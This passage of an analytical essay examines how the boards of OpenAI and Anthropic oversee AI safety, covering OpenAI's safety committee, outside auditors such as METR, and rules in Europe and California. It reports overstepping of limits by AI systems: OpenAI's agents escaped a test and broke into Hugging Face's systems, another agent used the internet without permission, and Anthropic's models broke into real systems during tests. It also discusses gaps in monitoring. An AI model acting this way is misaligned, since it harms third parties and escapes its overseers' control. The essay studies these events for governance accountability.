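In November 2025 Kolter would not tell O'Brien whether the committee had ever stopped or changed a release, because its proceedings were confidential. Six months later he had to answer in court, in a lawsuit that OpenAI co-founder Elon Musk had brought over the company's move away from its nonprofit origins. Kolter testified that "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay". On many other occasions the committee had asked for more information before its final review, which had also delayed models. He said nobody had pushed back.

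Kolter's testimony is some of the best public evidence about the conduct of any AI company's board. He was under oath, and a delay is costly and hard to fake. As a defendant, OpenAI had an interest in showing that nonprofit oversight worked, but that is not a good reason to doubt that the two requests happened.

The importance of these requests is harder to judge. Not For Private Gain points out that the public does not know when or why the committee made them. The number of releases the committee had reviewed also matters. Two requests in ten reviews would suggest a demanding committee, while two in 60 would suggest one that rarely objected. A three-day delay to finish paperwork would be much weaker evidence than a three-month delay after a failed test.

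The lack of pushback may mean that executives respect the committee, or that it has never asked for anything they badly wanted to refuse. A stronger test would be a request that made OpenAI lose its lead over a competitor.

### Who knew about the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test and, without being told to, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Such agents carry out long tasks without a person directing each step. According to OpenAI (2026), the more capable of the two models involved was a research prototype that it never intended to release. The committee's best-known power, to halt a release, would therefore not have helped. The committee would have needed to know about risks during development, which the 2025 agreements also cover.

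*OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) quotes a *New York Times* report that two employees had emailed top executives months before the incident, worried that OpenAI was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests. The executives replied that testing had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. The employees said that OpenAI added no security measures in response. The company later acknowledged gaps in its monitoring.

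The later dates in this table come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the technical report that OpenAI published with it.

| Date in 2026 | Who knew | What they knew or did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Months before July | Two employees and top executives | The employees warned about the tests, and the executives pressed on |
| Late May | An internal team | Saw an agent using the internet without permission |
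| 27 June | On-call staff | Traced an alert to a cybersecurity test and advised that stopping it was not required |
| 5–7 July | Incident responders | Found and repaired a serious compromise of an internal system, after which testing resumed |
| 11–13 July | Apparently nobody at OpenAI | Agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face and the public | Hugging Face disclosed the break-in |
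| 19–20 July | Responders | Investigated a new alert, stopped the test, connected it to the break-in and told Hugging Face |
| 21 July | The public and the committee | OpenAI disclosed its role and said it was regularly briefing the committee |

OpenAI's announcement on 21 July is the earliest public sign that directors knew about the incident. OpenAI said the committee was overseeing the company's review of the incident and receiving regular briefings on the new controls, but did not say when the briefings began. Directors might have heard about the agents' behaviour in May, or only after Hugging Face publicly disclosed the break-in.

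The later accounts do not fill this gap. OpenAI's technical report says the teams handling the incident reported regularly to executive leadership. Its closing paragraph says the repairs went through the company's usual safety governance, then describes the committee's role in general terms. OpenAI's shorter account does not mention the committee. *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch report, says Kolter had not commented publicly on the incidents by early September. OpenAI did not answer TechCrunch's question about what Kolter thought of its approach to safety.

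There is no public evidence that any of the four warnings before the break-in reached a director at the time. This may have been less serious than it looks in hindsight. A large technology company gets many security alerts, and directors who heard about every one would soon stop reading them. The on-call staff who let the test continue on 27 June may have dealt with dozens of similar alerts that turned out to be harmless.

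The employees' emails and the compromise of 5 July are harder to excuse. The emails concerned a policy rather than a single alert, and top executives had already decided to reject the advice. A committee responsible for safety would want to know when executives put a release date ahead of a safety concern, particularly since the 2025 agreements require the company's directors to consider only the mission in such decisions. In July, OpenAI restarted its tests two days after opening a security incident. The leaders handling the response had not understood how the agents were working together, so they could not have given the committee a full account, but they could have told it that something had gone badly wrong.

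OpenAI partly agrees. Its shorter account says some early signals "should have" led to an earlier response, but its technical report, published the same day, says only that they "could have".

Eight weeks passed between the internal team's discovery in late May and the public announcement. That is much shorter than GM's ten years, but the agents needed only about three days to break into Hugging Face's systems. A committee that waits for its next scheduled meeting could easily learn about such an incident after it is over.

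### The pause in training

In response, OpenAI had stopped all training and use of the research model by 25 July. It also paused reinforcement learning, a form of training, on its latest models intended for release, and moved staff to security and safety work. On 26 August OpenAI said that its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold and that the work had come at significant cost. According to Not For Private Gain, the company restarted its largest training run two days later.

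If the committee asked for the pause, or made the company meet conditions before restarting, this would be strong evidence that its oversight has an effect. But executives had their own reasons to stop. OpenAI's agents had broken into another company, and reporters and regulators were asking questions. In its account of the pause, OpenAI does not say who ordered it or whether the committee approved the restart.

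### Not For Private Gain's assessment

In September 2026, Not For Private Gain checked OpenAI's 20 commitments. It concluded that OpenAI had kept five, including the one on the committee's power to halt releases, for which it relied on Kolter's testimony. It presumed that OpenAI had kept another eight, mostly because it had seen no sign of a breach. It judged three potentially broken and one partly kept, and left three undecided. Nearly a year after the deal, outsiders therefore could not confirm compliance with most of the terms.

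The group's authors are lawyers and campaigners, so they are not neutral. One of them, Nathan Calvin of the nonprofit Encode, received a subpoena from OpenAI during the Musk lawsuit. But in 2025 he told O'Brien he was "cautiously optimistic", especially if Kolter's committee could hire staff, and called Kolter a good choice. Most of the group's complaints are also about what OpenAI has not published, so the company could easily correct them if they were wrong.

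The most practical complaint is about staffing. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation employed anyone to help oversee the company, although the Foundation had hired people to give away money. The Foundation also had no chief executive. Without their own staff, part-time directors must rely on employees of the company they oversee to choose what they read and to check whether managers kept their promises.

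The Foundation can afford to hire specialists. It holds $167 billion, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). Twenty specialists at $500,000 each would cost $10 million a year, or about 0.006% of that. Much of the Foundation's wealth is in OpenAI shares, which it cannot spend directly, but the company must provide reasonable staff and resources for free anyway.

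Before Christiano joined, nine of the Foundation's ten directors also sat on the company's board. Not For Private Gain counted six of the ten with commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. Two of them had joined in July and run financial companies that are OpenAI customers. The overlap lets the Foundation's directors hear the company's plans early, but it weakens the reason for a separate Foundation, which is that someone should be able to refuse the company without also being responsible for its success.

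Bret Taylor, who chairs the boards of both the nonprofit and the company, testified in the Musk case that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety", and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". He was answering a question about whether the nonprofit had staff for safety research, so he may not have been thinking about oversight. "Grantmaking organization" is still a strange description of the body that has the power to stop a dangerous release.

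*Not For Private Gain* also listed what the company's first yearly mission report should cover, including when the committee had used its powers and how it had learned of safety incidents. The report was due around the end of October, and the company had not published it by early September.

### Changes since the incident

OpenAI has dealt with one complaint by appointing Christiano as the second director who sits only on the Foundation's board, about six weeks before the deadline. *OpenAI Report Card* calls this the bare minimum, since nine of 11 directors still sit on both boards. That is fair on the numbers, but it gives OpenAI too little credit for choosing Christiano. OpenAI could have met the requirement with someone who knew little about AI or did not think it dangerous.

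The company is also rewriting its Preparedness Framework, the policy it uses to decide whether a model is safe enough to release, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The existing version dates from April 2025, so it does not mention the committee's power under the agreements to require safety measures. Not For Private Gain objected that OpenAI had promised to update the policy before any model reached the "critical" level of capability, but gave its Astra model that designation before finishing the update. OpenAI released Astra in early September. The committee's handling of that release would be more informative than anything in the policy's text.

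In its technical report, OpenAI promises clearer internal rules on which behaviour staff must report, which teams must respond and who can stop or restart the work. For the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The planned rules don't cover which incidents must be reported to the directors or how quickly, a gap that GM's board also had. OpenAI could easily fix this by requiring executives to tell Kolter within a day whenever a model gets out of its test environment.

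The committee may also find it harder to hear bad news because OpenAI dissolved its Preparedness team, which monitored catastrophic risks, and gave the work to other groups. *OpenAI Report Card* dates this to just before the Hugging Face incident, while the OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), an AI-generated summary of news reports, dates it to afterwards. The other groups may do the work just as well, but the committee has lost a team that worked only on the subject it oversees.

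In early October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, two of whom had worked on the investigation into the incident. They wrote to the committee and to two other OpenAI bodies. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, said the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak. They denied leaking information to a reporter or dealing with outsiders beyond what their jobs required. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reported that OpenAI responded with an internal memo and a public statement.

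The dismissals may have been justified, but the letter is still a useful test of the committee because it was addressed to the directors and so did not depend on managers to pass it on. A diligent committee would interview some of the remaining safety staff without their managers present and ask whether they still felt able to report problems. More encouragingly, Mikita Balesni, one of the three, had discussed his work with board members, according to the letter, so at least some safety staff had direct contact with directors.

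OpenAI has since let outside researchers work inside the company to assess its models and safeguards (OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, November 2026). These researchers could give the committee information that does not depend on executives.

### What would settle the open questions

The committee does well on structure. Its chair has no vote on the company's board, two members are AI experts, and it can stop a release. Its main structural weaknesses are the overlapping boards and the apparent lack of staff. There is less evidence on its conduct, but what exists is favourable, because the committee has asked for delays at least twice. The evidence on its effect is the weakest. Some models came out later than planned, but nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether they were safer, and the employees' warning about testing changed nothing.

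The documents that would answer the remaining questions mostly exist already, or should.

| Open question | Where the answer should be |
| --- | --- |
| Which decisions can the committee block, and can it act alone? | The contract giving it approval rights, and the Foundation board's written consent setting out its authority |
| How serious were the two delays? | The formal requests, the company's replies and a list of every release the committee reviewed |
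| When did directors first hear about the agents? | Briefing papers and messages to the committee from May to July 2026 |
| Did anyone tell directors about the employees' emails? | The emails, and any later messages in which executives passed them on |
| Who ordered the pause in training and approved the restart? | The committee's minutes for July and August 2026 |
| Does the committee have its own staff? | The agreement under which the company supports the Foundation, and the committee's budget |

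OpenAI could not safely publish all of this, since some of the papers would describe security weaknesses. But it could publish a one-page list of the dates on which it briefed the committee between May and July without revealing any secrets.

Investigators may get the papers first. California's attorney general is looking into the Hugging Face incident, and in October the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, demanded documents about safety incidents from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to *OpenAI Report Card*. Investigators in both cases could focus on what the company did and never ask what its directors knew. California's attorney general has a particular reason to ask because he accepted the committee's oversight as a condition of letting OpenAI restructure.

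## Outside audits of AI companies and what they show about their boards

Directors of OpenAI and its competitors depend largely on managers for evidence about their companies' models. On 29 September 2026, leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump, promising to let outsiders check some of that evidence. Trump's administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI of any kind.

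The two-page Accord has four layers, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). Each company should have controls that monitor what its models can do and how they behave, during training and in use. An internal team should check that the controls work, and so should an independent outside auditor or evaluator. An independent board committee should receive reports from both and make sure that the company fixes the problems they find.

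### A committee meeting by 31 January

The companies agreed on dates with the administration's AI task force in early December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that each company should form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a plan for its technical controls by 31 December 2026. Minimum internal standards for the controls should be in place by 31 January 2027. Under the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, each company "will aim to have an independent committee of its board meet" by the same day to review compliance.

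So the directors' part is only an aim. The timing also limits what a first meeting could achieve, because an auditor hired on 31 December would have had a month to work and the standards might be a day old. The committee could confirm that the team, the auditor and the standards existed, but it could hardly know whether they were any good.

All of this is voluntary. Trump called the Accord morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. Duball describes the result as self-regulation in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The companies have not set a deadline for the auditors to finish.

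The Accord also leaves open who counts as an auditor and what makes one independent. Avani Desai, who runs the technology assessment firm Schellman, warned in *Schellman CEO* (2026) that two companies could keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. An audit firm might help design a company's controls and then audit them, or agree to a scope so narrow that it leaves out the main risks. In a Federal News Network commentary, *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), Patrick Sullivan of the audit firm A-LIGN also called for rules, partly to stop careless auditors from undercutting careful ones.

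Both firms would profit from rules that favoured established auditors, but their worry is reasonable, as Arthur Andersen's conflicts of interest at Enron showed.

Ajeya Cotra raises a more basic objection in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026). She argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful model might try to escape human control, and that companies do not make standardised claims about risk that anyone could verify. Cotra works at METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, but wrote in her own name. Her argument is more persuasive because METR could expect more work and influence from a boom in auditing. If she is right, even an independent and competent auditor can give only an informed opinion about this kind of risk, which is much less than investors get from a financial audit.

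### METR moves into Anthropic's offices

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that AI companies let outside evaluators work inside them permanently. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had started to receive access similar to an employee's. Six METR staff have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk team, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026). Anthropic does not pay METR, which refuses donations from AI companies and their employees.

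Under the new arrangement, Anthropic gave up its right to block METR's publications. It can still require METR to remove information in narrow categories, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of how its models are built. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified (Сизов, 2026, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*). The previous terms were much weaker. When METR (2026) evaluated Claude Mythos 5.1 that summer, Anthropic could edit the text of METR's summary.

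Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which examiners work permanently inside the largest banks. The comparison is fair for access but not for power, since METR is there by invitation and cannot compel Anthropic to do anything. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, is not really independent, and could lose any authority it has if Anthropic chose to take it away.

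On independence, Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. The field is small. METR began as part of the Alignment Research Center, whose founder, Paul Christiano, was later a trustee of the trust that chooses most of Anthropic's directors and now sits on OpenAI's safety committee. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that critics have also attacked evaluators for their links to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement with a long-standing interest in AI catastrophe. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) describes similar doubts about the field's independence and its science.

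Anthropic's other evaluators include Accenture, a consulting firm with more conventional conflicts of interest. Accenture has been a partner of Anthropic since 2025 and helps other companies use Anthropic's models. It is far too large to depend on Anthropic's business, but it would presumably prefer not to tell its clients that those models are dangerous. METR has no sales to lose, though its staff may find it awkward to criticise their friends. Both problems would push an evaluator towards leniency, so neither is a reason to ignore a critical finding.

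### What METR concluded

METR has been willing to criticise Anthropic. In May, METR (2026) reviewed part of Anthropic's February risk report, in which the company argued that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate. For example, Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR expected the company to revise the report in response.

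Anthropic published its next risk report in August. METR's October review of the section on misalignment, meaning models that pursue aims their makers did not intend, was fairly light. It relied only on the internal version of the report (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed any part of it, but it made no redactions, and METR did not change its conclusions. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do catastrophic harm. METR had much less confidence in the company's safeguards, and examples withheld from the public led it to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

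That reasoning should make a director uncomfortable. If the risk is low because models are weak, the risk will rise as they improve, unless the safeguards improve too.

METR had far more access for its November work on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that from 12 August to 29 October METR received benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal training data and interviews with researchers. It did not ask to use the unreleased models itself. Most of the team judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or three times as fast would not have surprised them. In METR's main analysis, scores on an index of many benchmarks rose at 1.9 times their earlier rate, but other plausible assumptions gave between 1.1 and 2.9 times.

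METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, so readers cannot check most of METR's reasoning. METR wrote that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal". Anthropic said it removed the evidence because the information could help other AI developers move faster. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder in charge of Anthropic's safety policy, said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and accepted that the redactions made its work harder to check.

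The commercial reason for the redactions is plausible, and a safety group might also not want to help other companies accelerate. But they cover evidence about how fast the danger is growing. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) argues that Congress should subpoena the full report.

Preparing for outside scrutiny can also uncover problems. In July, Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of its models' cybersecurity tests and found three cases in which a model had broken into real systems. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that staff collecting material for METR in August found a set of records the search had missed, which included a fourth break-in. A wider search of 481 million records found no others as serious.

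### Why a good audit says little about directors

An auditor who examines models or controls checks what management tells the board, but not whether the directors read it, understood it or acted on it. METR's summary of the evidence it saw in November lists training data, benchmark scores, forecasts and interviews with relevant staff. All of this is evidence about Anthropic's research, and someone could read it all without learning whether any non-executive director had asked a question.

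A clean audit is only weak evidence that a company has a good board. Good directors tend to insist on good controls, but engineers and managers build those controls, often without much help from directors. Suppose that controls work at 90% of companies with good boards and 70% of companies with bad ones. A clean audit would then raise an investor's estimate of the chance that a board is good from 50% to only 56%.

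The Accord does not close this gap. Under its terms, auditors report to a committee of directors, much as BP's independent expert did, but nobody reports on the committee. When the committee meets in January to review the company's compliance, one of the things it will check is that the committee itself exists. In the Accord's defence, directors are probably more likely to act on a written finding from an outsider than on a rumour, and the finding also gives a later investigator something to trace.

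### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could also, in principle, judge the company's directors. It holds a special class of shares that lets it elect and remove some directors, and it now elects a majority of the board. In 2023, Anthropic described the trustees as having no financial stake in the company, choosing their own successors and receiving advance notice of certain major decisions. The purposes of both the company and the Trust include managing the risks of advanced AI, so the trustees have a reason to care whether directors oversee those risks.

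The power to remove directors is much stronger than any power a hired board reviewer has, but the trustees cannot use it to overrule a single decision. A public dismissal over safety would also cause a crisis, as happened when OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman. Anthropic disclosed in 2023 that a large enough majority of shareholders could change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent. A trustee who expected that might be reluctant to start a conflict.

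The trustees can use their power well only if they know how directors behave. They receive some information. Under the 2025 version of Anthropic's safety policy, the chief executive and the executive in charge of the policy decided whether the company could proceed with a more dangerous model. Before proceeding, they had to share their decision, the supporting report and any outside feedback with the board and the Trust. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists further changes to governance and review.

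This gets outside criticism to the right people, at least in principle. But the executives had already decided by then, and the rule required them only to send the papers. Anthropic has published much more about METR's access to its staff than about what directors or trustees do with METR's conclusions.

### Following one finding to the board

METR's criticism of Anthropic's August risk report shows what evidence of a board's response would look like. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. According to Brinsa, the company was less sure in the private version. It estimated a factor just below two and thought this was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly be above two. METR calculated that one of the company's main indicators implied a speedup of 1.97 times.

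The difference matters because Anthropic's safety policy has an early-warning threshold for this kind of acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold.

Directors are entitled to read the private version and METR's full findings, so the redactions may not have affected them. These records would show whether and how directors used that right.

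| Record | A sign of real oversight | A sign of a formality |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The board pack for the August risk report | Non-executives received the private version before publication | They received the public version or a few slides |
| Messages sending METR's findings to the board | Directors received METR's own text within days | They received management's summary weeks later |
| Minutes, notes and emails from the following weeks | Directors questioned METR without executives present | The board "noted" the findings |
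| The decision on whether the company had crossed the threshold | Directors tested management's reasons and recorded their own | Management decided and told them afterwards |
| Later papers on the same subject | They name a change, the person responsible and the date it was finished | The subject disappears |
| Letters between the board and the Trust | Trustees asked how directors had responded | Trustees received only what the public could read |

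The table refers to non-executives because Amodei and his sister Daniela are both executives and directors, so nearly any serious finding reaches "a director" at once. Tokyo Electric's tsunami estimate reached a director quickly for the same reason.

A board can reject METR's view and still pass if it asked another expert, studied the disagreement and stated its reasons. It can also pass if it accepted the finding, reviewed the existing precautions and decided they were enough.

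Anthropic changed its position on 10 November, five days after METR published its assessment, stating in an amended share-offering filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. The directors may have insisted on the change, but McCandlish may have already decided on it, or the company's lawyers may not have wanted to sell shares while a respected evaluator was publicly contradicting its risk report. American law makes directors liable for misleading statements in such a filing, which gives them a good reason to read it, but they often authorise an executive to sign amendments for them. The filing alone does not show who prompted the change, but the board's emails from that week would.

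The same records would be useful for problems that no auditor found. Anthropic also disclosed in its August report that it had processed 133 million chats with contractors without the filters meant to stop its models from helping to make biological weapons. This lasted eleven months, until April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. A technical auditor would ask why the filters were off and whether anyone had misused the models, while someone assessing the board would start by asking when a non-executive director first heard about it.

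METR could collect much of this evidence itself. It already has six people inside the company, and it knows when it made each criticism and how serious each one was. If Anthropic let them read the relevant board papers, METR could list its main findings publicly, with the date each one reached the directors and what changed afterwards, without revealing technical secrets. But METR would be judging how well the directors responded to its own criticism, so a second assessor should check any case in which the board rejected its advice.

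### The rules in Europe and California

Two sets of rules already set governance requirements for AI companies. One is the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, which is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed it. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which contains the governance duties.

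Under that chapter, a company should make clear who is responsible for overseeing, managing and monitoring its most serious risks, and who provides assurance about them. It can satisfy the oversight part by assigning it to a board committee or another suitable independent body. The people responsible also need enough money, staff and access to information. The code also says companies should promote a healthy risk culture. One sign it suggests is that staff say in an anonymous survey that they are comfortable raising concerns.

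This is fairly close to what bank supervisors look for, but the assurance goes to the board and covers the company's risk processes, and nobody has to give an opinion on the board itself. The European Commission can demand documents and evaluate models when it enforces the AI Act, so it could ask for a committee's minutes in a particular case. That is still far less scrutiny than banks get from the European Central Bank, which scores their governance every year.

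California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, legally requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. The framework must describe, among other things, the company's internal governance and how it uses outside assessors. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a violation. Legislators removed a requirement for yearly independent audits before passing the bill. In a reply reproduced in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei says that Anthropic had argued for a stronger version than the one that passed.

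A company whose framework promised that directors would approve every major release could therefore be penalized for skipping that approval. But the company writes the framework itself, so it has a reason to promise little. Nathan Calvin of Encode complained that Anthropic had written a separate, weaker compliance framework with no binding provisions on models it uses internally. Amodei said the separate document was necessary for flexibility. He has a point, since a company that could be fined for breaking any ambitious promise would soon stop making them, but the legally enforceable document may then be the less demanding one.

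One provision of SB 53 could produce direct evidence about directors. Large developers must give employees who work on catastrophic risk an anonymous way to report dangers, and must share those reports and the company's responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter. At GM, no rule required anyone to tell the board about a serious defect. The law does not require directors to reply to the reports, but an investigator in California could now ask for the dated warnings that the company had to share with them and check what they did next.
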